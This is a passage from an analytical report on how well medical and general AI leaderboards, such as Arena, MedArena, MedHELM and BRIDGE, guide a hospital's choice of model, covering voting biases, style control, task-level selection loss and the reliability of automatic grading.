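A gain of 20 points raises an even chance of winning to only 53%, but it can move a model up many places, because only 34 points separated the first model from the fifteenth on Arena's list of November 2026. This bias therefore affects buyers less if they look at ratings rather than ranks. Votes cast after release also dilute the bias. Arena said that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

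A different problem arises when the variants really differ, and new votes do not solve it. Two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena sees it as a benefit that its votes help companies find their best model. This benefits a hospital only if voters like what the hospital needs.

Companies can also train their models on prompts from Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a model judge instead of human voters, so the experiment is indirect evidence about Arena's ranking.

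Access to this data could matter to a hospital that wants to run an open-weight model on its own computers. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and said that any developer may submit as many variants as the site can handle. Several of the critics disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

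### Separating style from content

Voters may also choose an answer for its length or layout. Arena tries to remove this influence with style control, which adds features of the text to the Bradley-Terry formula that turns votes into ratings. Let x be the difference between two answers in some feature, such as the amount of bold text, and let c be the feature's weight. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b) − cx))

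A computer estimates c together with the models' coefficients a and b, which describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same amount of bold text. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emotional tone because newer models seemed more expressive than older ones.

Style control adjusts only for measured features. It adjusts for padding and useful detail in the same way, because both make an answer longer. It also involves no fact-checking, so a confident false statement in plain text remains as much of a problem as it was before the correction.

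### MedArena's clinicians and ratings

MedArena avoids some of these problems by restricting who can vote and excluding companies' private variants. By 1 November 2025, Wu and colleagues had collected 1,571 votes from 357 users on 12 models. Among users who gave their credentials, more than 84% were physicians, and 62% had at least five years of licensed experience.

MedArena did not verify that all its users were clinicians. The site asks clinicians outside the United States for credentials but does not check them, and about a third of users were outside the country in March 2025, according to *MedArena.ai* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2025). The paper's sample of prompts includes a question about whether to blend broccoli for a newborn baby, which a clinician seems unlikely to have asked.

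The table gives the ratings for the ten models with enough votes. The last column ranks them by the cautious rule in Arena's founding paper, which lets models with overlapping intervals share a rank.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Share of contests won | Cautious rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,128 | 1,093–1,173 | 58% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1,103 | 1,074–1,138 | 53% | 1 |
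| Perplexity Sonar (Llama 3.1) | 1,021 | 983–1,064 | 41% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,007 | 959–1,056 | 41% | 3 |
| o3-mini | 992 | 955–1,040 | 35% | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 989 | 939–1,041 | 38% | 3 |
| o1 | 981 | 934–1,033 | 38% | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 952 | 899–1,008 | 33% | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 865 | 812–921 | 23% | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 792 | 541–943 | 20% | 6 |

These figures don't match other parts of the paper. The abstract puts Gemini 2.5 Pro among the top three models, but the table leaves it out. The text gives the top model's rating as 1,110 instead of 1,128, and calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest-rated model, although Gemini 1.5 Flash is below it in the table.

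A rating gap is easier to judge as a probability. Wu and colleagues copied Arena's rating settings, so a 400-point lead should again mean odds of ten to one. The leader is 263 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gives

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−263/400)) = 0.82

We would therefore expect clinicians to prefer Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in about four out of five contests between the two. Its 25-point lead over GPT-4o means they would be expected to prefer it in only 54% of contests. Confirming a lead that small from direct contests alone would take about 740 votes, but MedArena had an average of 24 for each pair of models. The votes separate two leaders from six models that share third place, but they do not establish an order within either group.

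Results by specialty are even less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in neurology by winning 8 of 13 contests, but a model with an even chance in each contest would win at least 8 of them 29% of the time.

MedArena's ratings are also old. Wu and colleagues had collected more than 1,200 votes by late April 2025, less than two months after the site opened, but collected fewer than 400 more over the next six months. Arena was still adding models in October 2026, while MedArena's published table does not include the models a hospital would be choosing among today.

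### What clinicians asked, and why they chose

The prompts are probably MedArena's most useful result. A third asked for factual recall (for example, whether surgeons routinely place stents inside the skull to treat a stroke), about a third concerned treatment, and about a fifth described a case and asked for a diagnosis or the next step. The rest covered patient communication, documentation and miscellaneous requests. In about 20% of conversations, the clinician replied to the models before voting.

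Voters gave a written reason for only 153 of the 1,571 votes. GPT-4o mini sorted these comments into groups. About a third praised depth and detail, a fifth mentioned accuracy, and a tenth mentioned references or current guidelines. Clinicians who explained their votes may have had different priorities from those who didn't.

Most voters probably decided too quickly to check the answers thoroughly. The median length was 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others, so a typical pair has roughly 1,300 words. Reading both at 240 words a minute would take more than five minutes, but the median voter took 55 seconds, and only about one in ten took more than five and a half minutes. Some may have started reading while the answers were still appearing, but many must have skimmed.

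Layout influences votes more when people read quickly. Wu and colleagues found that bold text had a weight of 0.63 and lists a weight of −0.40. On the usual log-odds scale, having one standard deviation more bold text than the competing response would raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, while the same difference in lists would lower it to 40%. Length, headings and citations had no statistically significant effect once the analysis included the other features.

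Wu and colleagues conclude that style does not significantly affect the rankings, because ratings with and without style control have a correlation of 0.96. The correlation is high partly because the models' ratings are far apart overall. Style control still raises Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 50 points and lowers Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by 46, which puts GPT-4o first among the ten models.

### What the votes leave untested

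Few of MedArena's prompts concern documentation, and those that do rarely resemble writing a patient's record. One clinician asked for a "dot phrase", a reusable block of text, for assessing a thyroid nodule. Another asked for a letter appealing an insurer's refusal to pay for a heart failure drug. A template contains no patient's history, so the model cannot leave out an allergy or invent an examination finding. Because users could not enter identifiable records, the votes did not measure how faithfully models summarize records.

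There is little evidence even for templates. Knowledge, treatment and case questions make up about 87% of the prompts, which leaves about 210 votes for everything else. Even if all of those votes were about documentation, each of the 12 models would have appeared only about 35 times, and its win rate would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The real number of documentation votes is smaller, so the margin is wider. For the same reason, the finding that 75% of comments on documentation praised depth and detail probably comes from fewer than 20 comments.

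The voters' preference for detail may also be a poor guide to the quality of discharge summaries, where extra detail can hide the one medication change that the next doctor needs to see.

The votes also don't measure how often a wrong answer won. Voters' comments show that specialists catch some errors. One voter rejected a model's description of a brain tissue image because it had invented a balloon-shaped structure, and another noticed a reference that did not exist. But a doctor who asks which antifungal drug is least likely to harm the liver may not know the answer, and so may miss a mistake. Independent specialists could estimate how often wrong answers win by checking a sample of winning and losing answers. Without such a check, a high rating may reflect accuracy, presentation or both. LMArena recognizes the difference, saying that its biomedical users "don't need models that 'sound'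 correct".

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MedArena and MedHELM

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked ninth of ten models on MedArena but tied for third of nine on MedHELM. Five models appear in both, and the table compares their MedArena ratings with their results in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*.

| Model | MedArena rating | MedHELM win rate | MedHELM note-writing score |
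|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,103 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,007 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| o3-mini | 992 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 989 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 865 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

MedArena and MedHELM agree on the order of five of the ten pairs of models, so τ is zero, both for the overall win rate and for note writing. Five models are too few to show that the two rankings are unrelated in general. Three of the five disagreements involve Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A hospital that used MedArena to choose one of these five models for writing notes would have picked GPT-4o, with a selection loss of 0.05 on MedHELM's scale of 0 to 1. It would have rejected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second-best model for notes.

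Chance is unlikely to explain Claude's low rating on MedArena, because the whole interval around that rating lies below those of seven other models. Formatting explains part of it, since controlling for style narrows the gap between Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 257 points to 161 (in a second set of ratings that differs slightly from the main table). Claude still ranks ninth after that adjustment. The rest could come from a difference in what the two rankings measure. Models rate higher on MedArena when clinicians like reading their answers, whereas most of MedHELM's benchmarks compare answers with a fixed correct one, regardless of layout.

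MedHELM's results on note writing are also uncertain. Three model judges score the notes, and an earlier version of the paper, *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), compared those scores with clinicians' ratings of 31 visit notes. The agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.67. Clinicians agreed with one another somewhat better, at 0.46, and even a simple measure of word overlap agreed with them at 0.45. Claude's lead of 0.02 over GPT-4o in note writing might therefore disappear or reverse if clinicians graded the notes. MedArena's votes cannot show whether it would, because the voters never saw the two models summarize the same patient's record.

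## Rankings built from realistic clinical tasks

Clinical task suites test models on work similar to a hospital's own, but their overall rankings combine dozens of tasks, and a hospital usually buys a model for only a few of them. On MedHELM and BRIDGE, the overall ranking separates strong models from weak ones on most tasks. The top-ranked model is often not the best one for a particular task, though it usually scores only slightly lower than the best. The reliability of the scores is a bigger concern, because automatic grading of written text can rank models very differently than experts do.

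### MedHELM's total and its parts

MedHELM sorts its 121 tasks into five categories: support for clinical decisions, note writing, communication with patients, help with research, and administration. Clinicians who were asked to sort the draft subcategories into these five categories chose the intended one 96.7% of the time. The categories therefore make sense to clinicians, but a model that is good at one task in a category may still be poor at another.

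The suite has 14 private benchmarks, 16 public ones and 7 that require permission. The team worked with Stanford's hospital system to build private benchmarks for tasks that had no existing dataset, such as sorting referrals. It also added care plans from Nigeria and counselling material from India. Buyers can't inspect the private items, so a hospital that handles referrals differently from Stanford can't easily tell how much the difference matters.

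*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* evaluates nine models from 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini tied for first with a win rate of 0.66. The table shows how much performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, a hospital would have lost in each category by choosing one of these two models instead of the best model for that category.

| Category | Range of scores | Best model | Loss with DeepSeek R1 | Loss with o3-mini |
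|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 0.76–0.89 | DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Note generation | 0.74–0.85 | DeepSeek R1, o3-mini | 0 | 0 |
| Decision support | 0.63–0.77 | o3-mini | 0.07 | 0 |
| Research assistance | 0.65–0.75 | o3-mini | 0.05 | 0 |
| Administration | 0.53–0.63 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At this level the overall rank works well. Single benchmarks vary more, as the paper's scores for four of them show.

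| Model | Win rate | Discharge summaries | Visit notes | Billing codes | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
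| GPT-4o mini | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Choosing a model by overall rank would have caused no selection loss for discharge summaries, because the two overall leaders also wrote the best summaries. The overall and discharge-summary rankings agree on 27 of the 33 untied pairs of models (82%), but 20 of those 27 pairs compare one of the top four models with one of the bottom five. Among the bottom five, the rankings agree on only three of nine untied pairs, so the overall rank would not have helped a hospital limited to those models by price or privacy rules choose between them.

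The leading models did worse on structured work. On billing codes, o3-mini scored 0.11 lower than GPT-4o and both Claude models. On turning a researcher's question into a database query, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.08 and GPT-4o scored 0.32. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini have the same win rate, but o3-mini's query score was more than three times as high.

The paper also estimates what it cost to evaluate each model, from $805 for GPT-4o mini to $1,850 for DeepSeek R1. It recommends the Claude models as a good balance, with a win rate of 0.63 for about $1,550. These totals include the fees for the model judges that grade the written answers. In the preprint, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) listed the two parts separately. Grading cost between $766 and $960 per model, while running the model cost $39 for GPT-4o mini and $779 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A hospital pays mainly for running the model, and on that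 measure Claude was twenty times as expensive as GPT-4o mini, not twice. (All the figures are upper bounds, based on prices in May 2025.)

### Different leaders for different tasks on BRIDGE

BRIDGE covers more models and more languages. Wu and colleagues drew its 87 tasks from 59 collections of clinical text. Thirty-five tasks are in English, 16 in Chinese, 14 in Spanish and the rest in six other languages. Sixty-eight of the tasks come from record notes or published case reports and the other 19 from online consultations, so the MedHELM paper is wrong to say that BRIDGE does not use real patient records.

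Wu and colleagues tested 95 models and averaged each model's scores over all the tasks. With no examples in the prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash led with 44.8, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o with 44.2 each. The margins of error were about 0.8 points either way, so these scores are too close to rank the three models reliably.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on US licensing questions but 44.2 on BRIDGE, a drop that Wu and colleagues call sobering. But if every model had lost 48 points, the exam would still have predicted the BRIDGE ranking perfectly. Scores also depend on how each task is measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.6 at judging whether one statement follows from another, which is measured by the share of correct answers. It scored 33.8 on summaries, which are measured by word overlap with a reference text, so even an excellent summary in different words would score far below 100.

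The results by type of task are more informative about rank. The table compares the best model for each type with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall leader.

| Type of task | Best model | Best score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | gpt-oss-120B | 70.9 | 68.3 | 2.6 |
| Judging whether a statement follows | DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 1.9 |
| Rating how similar two texts are | HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 48.5 | 30.2 | 18.3 |
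| Assigning standard codes | DeepSeek-R1 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 0.6 |
| Extracting medical terms | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.4 | 49.4 | 0 |
| Extracting events with details | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.8 | 31.8 | 0 |
| Answering questions | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.4 | 16.7 | 1.7 |
| Summarizing | Gemma 2 27B | 34.7 | 32.8 | 1.9 |

Six models came first in at least one type of task, and some of them rank low overall. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B came first in classification but 37th overall, and Google's Gemma 2 27B came first in summarizing but 32nd overall. Few hospitals would buy a model for similarity ratings, and on every other type of task the overall leader scored less than three points below the best model.

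On summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for 16th place, 1.9 points (about 5%) below Gemma's top score. That gap probably overstates the true difference, because the best of 95 measured scores is usually partly due to luck. The ten highest-ranked models overall scored between 31.4 and 33.8 on summaries, which is 0.9 to 3.3 points below Gemma. The second-best summarizer was Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model that ranked 46th overall. A hospital that has to run a model on its own modest hardware could have missed it by reading only the overall list.

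Only one of the five summarizing tasks, MIMIC-IV BHC, involves writing an account of a hospital stay, as in a discharge summary. Harvard Medical School publishes the score for each task on the live leaderboard. In April 2026, among the 15 models that ranked highest overall, the overall order matched the order on this task for only 42 of 105 pairs (40%), a τ of −0.20. Two unrelated orderings of 15 models would often give a τ that far from zero, so the result is consistent with no relationship among these models. Qwen2.5-72B ranked 13th overall but scored highest of the 15 on this task, with 19.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 16.5, which is 3.4 points lower. Other developers built the second- and third-best models on this task from Qwen2.5-72B, so their scores are not independent evidence.

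### How the prompt changes the order

Wu and colleagues reran every test with five randomly chosen worked examples in the prompt. Scores rose for 91 of the 95 models, but by very different amounts. Gemini 1.5 Pro moved from fifth place to first, with 55.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from first to second, with 53.4. A buyer who planned to include examples but relied on the ranking without them would have chosen Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 2.1 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro when both had examples.

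The effect can be much larger further down the list. Mistral Small 3.1 was 0.6 points ahead of Llama 3.1 70B without examples but 9.6 points behind with them, because Llama gained more than 11 points and Mistral only about one. Still, the ten models that scored highest without examples kept their relative order in 35 of 43 untied pairs (81%) when the prompt included examples.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not help most of them, though 11 improved slightly. BRIDGE publishes a separate ranking for each way of prompting. For a hospital that will give its model a template and a few past letters, the ranking for prompts with examples is more relevant because it is closer to how the hospital will use the model.

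### What an average hides

The overall BRIDGE score combines percentages of correct answers with word-overlap scores, even though a point doesn't mean the same thing in both. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend comparing models within one type of task, where the measure is the same.

A single task can also account for much of the gap between two models' average scores. In April 2026, Google's Gemma 4 31B led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.9 points overall. On one task, predicting which patients would die in hospital, Gemma scored 87.1 and Gemini 32.9. Averaged over 87 tasks, that 54-point difference contributes 0.62 points, a third of Gemma's lead. The result is irrelevant to a hospital that only wants letters summarized.

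The weight each type of task gets depends largely on which datasets existed or which ones the team could build, not on how staff spend their time. Summaries make up 5 of BRIDGE's 87 tasks, or 6%, and the account of a hospital stay makes up 1%. In MedHELM, decision support has 12 benchmarks and administration has 5, so decision support counts more than twice as much in the win rate. *Medmarks* instead ranks models by a weighted mean win rate, which lets its builders correct such imbalances, but they still have to decide what matters most.

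Related datasets make the imbalance worse. Five of BRIDGE's tasks come from a single 2014 challenge on risk factors for heart disease, covering diabetes, coronary disease, cholesterol, blood pressure and medication. Together they have the same weight as all five summarizing tasks. A model that suits the style of those records scores higher on all five tasks, and the average counts each gain separately.

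Rankings also depend on how results are combined. In MedHELM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a higher win rate than GPT-4o, 0.63 to 0.58, but GPT-4o has a higher average score, 0.74 to 0.73. Buyers can avoid most of these problems by ignoring the overall scores and weighting the published task scores to match their own work.

### When the average is still the better guide

A score on one small test is noisy. On a test with 50 items, a few unusual records could reorder the models. Averaging over many benchmarks cancels much of this noise. When MedHELM grew from 35 benchmarks in the preprint to 37 in the journal version, no model's win rate changed by more than 0.02.

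A simple model shows when each is more useful. Suppose models differ on a hospital's task partly because of general ability, with standard deviation g, and partly because of a separate knack for that task, with standard deviation s. A suite so broad that it measures general ability exactly has this correlation with true performance on the task:

r(suite) = g / √(g² + s²)

A small test measures the right task but with random error e. Its correlation is

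r(test) = √((g² + s²) / (g² + s² + e²))

Suppose the measure is the share of discharge drafts that a reviewer would accept, with g at 4 percentage points and s at 3. The suite's correlation is then 4/5, or 0.80. If reviewers accept about 85% of drafts, a test with 50 drafts per model has an error of about 5 points and a correlation of 0.70, so the suite predicts better. The two are equal at about 90 drafts per model, and at 200 the test's correlation rises to 0.89.

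Once a buyer has narrowed the list to models of similar general ability, the 50-draft test can predict slightly better than the suite. If g falls to 2 points, the suite's correlation drops to 0.55, while the test's is 0.58. These inputs are invented, and real suites measure general ability imperfectly, but the example suggests using a suite to draw up a shortlist and results on the task itself to choose from it. A buyer can also combine the two, since their errors have different causes.

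### How well word overlap agrees with experts

All of this assumes that the task scores are sound. For classification and extraction they mostly are, because a program can check each answer. For summaries, BRIDGE uses ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. BRIDGE averages three versions of the score, based on shared single words, shared pairs of neighbouring words, and the longest shared sequence of words in the same order, with gaps allowed.

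If the reference is "Warfarin stopped on day two", a model that writes "Warfarin restarted on day two" matches four of the five words, two of the four pairs of adjacent words, and a sequence of four words in the same order, though not all adjacent. Its average score is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3, or 0.70, although the statement is dangerously wrong. A model that writes "The team withheld anticoagulation from the second day" is correct but shares only the word "day", and scores about 0.1. Some of these errors cancel over thousands of summaries, but a model that usually rephrases will still score lower than one that copies. Gemma 2 27B's lead in summarizing could therefore reflect its choice of words as much as its accuracy.

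*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such scores rank models. A team of ten experts wrote out the steps of sound reasoning for each of the 500 difficult medical questions in its benchmark, MedThink-Bench. Twelve models answered the questions and explained their reasoning. Experts graded the explanations, and the researchers compared the experts' ranking of the models with the rankings from automatic methods.

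| Method | τ with the experts' ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity (five measures, including ROUGE) | −0.39 to 0 | 30–50% |
| Model judge without the experts' steps | 0.06 | 53% |
| Model judge with the experts' steps | 0.88 | 94% |

Text similarity did no better than chance, and some measures may have done worse. GPT-4o mini, judging without the experts' steps, also did little better than chance. It scored all twelve models between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. It apparently gave high scores to explanations that sounded good. When it could check each explanation against the experts' steps, its scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 and its ranking of the models nearly matched the experts'.

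Scores also depend on which model is the judge. When given the experts' steps, larger judges scored Llama 3.3 70B's explanations between 0.52 and 0.55, but three small judges scored them between 0.70 and 0.89. Grading with GPT-4o mini took 52 minutes and cost less than a dollar, compared with about 62 hours for the experts. Because the experts first had to write the steps, a team saves effort only if it uses the same questions repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues tested explanations of exam-style answers, so a judge with a good checklist might do better or worse on discharge summaries.

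### MedHELM's jury

MedHELM's three model judges grade each written answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity on a five-point scale. They get instructions written for each benchmark rather than each item, and use a reference answer only when needed. This puts them somewhere between the two kinds of judge in MedThink-Bench.

The 20 clinicians who checked the jury graded 25 answers to patients' questions as well as the 31 visit notes. Over all 56 outputs, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. This difference of 0.04 doesn't support the paper's claim that the jury beat the clinicians' agreement with one another, because the preprint gives a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury. Agreement also varied by task. It was 0.63 for patients' questions, about twice as high as for visit notes.

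The researchers also tried juries made up of different models. The juries' scores had average correlations above 0.85, and the juries agreed on the best and worst model for 12 of the 13 written benchmarks, so the ranking doesn't depend much on which models are on the jury. But this check can't detect whether the juries agree because the models share a preference that clinicians don't.

The MedHELM scores for discharge summaries come from the same kind of jury, which the researchers did not validate on that benchmark. The 0.11 gap between the two leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be real, but nobody has shown that clinicians would see it.

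### When doctors and model judges choose different winners

Beijing Friendship Hospital and its partners tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 on real, anonymized cases from seven departments, including cardiology, ophthalmology and oncology, according to Beijing Daily's *首次大模型医学诊断能力测评在京完成* ("First test of large models' diagnostic ability completed in Beijing," July 2026). More than 400 doctors scored the answers without knowing which model had written them, and AI models graded them too. The doctors and the AI graders ranked different models first.

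Li Jian, a radiologist on the team, said that the AI graders accept only a standard answer, while real cases often have several reasonable ones. For example, a cardiologist who sees a patient with chest pain first suspects coronary disease, while a lung specialist first suspects a clot in the lung. This explanation is plausible, but the newspaper names neither winner and gives no scores. If the top models were nearly equal, two sets of graders could easily pick different winners while disagreeing very little.

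Senior and junior doctors also rated the models differently, as did doctors from different regions. A ranking by doctors therefore depends on which doctors the researchers recruit, and a hospital can't assume its own staff would rank the same model first.

In a smaller study, *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, two experts agreed on the worst of four models but ranked the other three differently. They judged the models' advice on handling blood thinners around surgery without knowing which model had given it. The first expert found Claude's advice clinically applicable most often, in 52% of ratings, followed by DeepSeek (46%) and Qwen (45%). The second put DeepSeek first with 59%, followed by Claude (54%) and Qwen (52%). Both put ChatGPT far behind, at 25% and 20%. Neither expert's ratings showed a statistically significant difference among the other three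 models.

### The newest standings

GPT-5 led MedHELM's February 2026 standings, just ahead of o4-mini. BRIDGE's 8 April 2026 update covers 107 models. Without examples in the prompt, the top five were Gemma 4 31B (46.7), Gemini 2.5 Flash (44.8), Gemma 4 26B (44.5), DeepSeek-R1 (44.3) and GPT-4o (44.2). On the five summarizing tasks, Gemma 4 31B averaged 34.1, about half a point below Gemma 2 27B. A buyer who chose the new overall leader would therefore have given up less summarizing performance than one who chose the old leader.

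Sophont first announced Medmarks with 20 benchmarks and 46 models, and it now has 30 benchmarks and 61 models. The benchmarks cover question answering, information extraction, medical calculations and open-ended clinical reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored highest. All the benchmarks are open, so a hospital could run them on a model that Medmarks hasn't tested, which it can't do with MedHELM's private datasets. But developers can also train their models on open benchmarks.

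The three suites have different leaders partly because they test different models. Wu and colleagues could use only models that their hospitals' privacy-compliant systems offered, and their original 95 did not include o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or any Claude model. All three rankings predate Gemini 4 Carbon, Arena's leader in November 2026. A hospital considering a model released that autumn would have to wait for an update or run the open benchmarks itself.

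## Whether medical models and medical leaderboards serve better than general ones

BRIDGE ranks medical models alongside general-purpose ones, and the evidence is mixed on whether a medical model does clinical work better than a general-purpose model of equal rank. Some products built for clinicians do well with doctors, but further training on medical text often leaves a model no better at handling records, and sometimes much worse. There is little evidence that a medical leaderboard made up of exam questions predicts clinical work better than a general leaderboard.

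### The *Nature Medicine* comparison

On 12 June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published the *Nature Medicine* study that started the dispute with OpenEvidence. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that they tested three general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two products for clinicians (UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence). The general-purpose models did better in all three evaluations, according to heise's *Medicine*, a German news report.

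Two of the evaluations used public material, MedQA's exam questions and HealthBench's health conversations. Spichak explains in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that a panel of three AI models assessed the answers. After peer reviewers objected that general-purpose models had probably seen the answers in training, the researchers added a third evaluation with 100 questions based on what physicians had asked. Three of 12 physicians rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it. Their 1,800 annotations are consistent with three ratings per answer for 100 questions and six systems. The sixth system was probably Google Search's AI Overview, which heise says the researchers included in one part of the study.

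OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. Besides the leaked questions, it alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power their own medical AI, and it had refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests as the journal requires. UpToDate objected that the study had a small sample, could not be reproduced, and lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a right answer.

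Leaked questions are a serious objection to the MedQA result but matter much less for the physicians' ratings, because the 100 questions used for those were not public. UpToDate has a point about reproducibility, since the researchers released their rubric and some sample questions but not the full set. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, found the physicians' ratings the most compelling part of the study, but she told Spichak that this kind of rating favours general-purpose models because they are more fluent and conversational.

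### The opposite result on OpenEvidence's questions

Later that month, 149 American physicians compared OpenEvidence with newer general-purpose models and preferred OpenEvidence. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in a single week. Each physician saw pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty and judged which was better on five scales.

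The main result is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, it was 24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. Although OpenEvidence led overall, the doctors rated it more accurate in only about 41% of its comparisons, less accurate in about 17% and equally accurate in the rest.

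OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors, although none of the researchers works for the company and they agreed the plan with it beforehand. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the raters had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who didn't. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its pairs, which may partly explain why it came last.

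Feng and colleagues note that the real questions in the NYU study came from an enterprise version of ChatGPT, while theirs came from OpenEvidence. In both studies, the winning side included the company whose users had asked the questions. Doctors may well use the two tools differently. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

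The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, however. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, on which the general-purpose models had won in the NYU study. The doctors again put OpenEvidence first, though its win difference for accuracy was smaller, at 14.1 points. The NYU study had used AI models instead of doctors to grade its HealthBench answers. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same pairs of answers as the doctors, its ranking had an average τ of −0.20 with theirs, so it ordered only 40% of pairs of systems the same way. It also favoured its own answers. But the AI judges generally agreed with the doctors on the best system, so biased judges may not explain the reversal either. The studies also tested different versions of most of the models.

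A hospital choosing a tool to answer doctors' questions can infer from this that the result depends on whose questions its own resemble. The dispute is of little help with discharge summaries, because Feng and colleagues excluded requests for documentation and summaries.

### Summaries by a small medical model and by GPT-4o

Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, compared GPT-4o with a medical model of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Doctors wrote 500 new cases, split about equally among summarizing, extracting facts from notes, answering questions about research papers, and answering medical questions with no document to read. Doctors then compared the outputs without knowing which model had produced them.

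| Task and quality | Preferred the medical model | Preferred GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, factual accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| Summaries, clinical relevance | 48% | 25% |
| Summaries, conciseness | 42% | 25% |
| Extraction, factual accuracy | 35% | 24% |

The paper's headline figure, that doctors preferred the medical model up to 92% more often, is the ratio of 48 to 25. The lead on summaries is still too large to be due to chance if doctors gave one independent verdict on each of the roughly 125 cases. On the same assumption, a gap like the one on extraction would occur by chance about one time in ten. On medical questions without a document, the small model's answers were no more clinically relevant than GPT-4o's.

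John Snow Labs, which developed the medical model, ran the study, and its doctors both wrote the cases and judged the answers. Kocaman and colleagues call these doctors employees in one place and external contractors in another. The doctors barely agreed with one another about factual accuracy. Single-rater agreement was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the formula, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Kocaman and colleagues concede that training for brevity may explain the model's lead in conciseness. The result is a good reason to include a small medical model in a local test, but it is too weak to justify buying one untested.

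### Medical models and their general-purpose relatives

Comparing a medical model with the general-purpose model it was built on is the clearest way to see what medical training adds. Wu and colleagues report several such pairs on BRIDGE, with scores averaged over all 87 tasks and no examples in the prompt.

| Medical model | Score | General-purpose model | Score | Difference |
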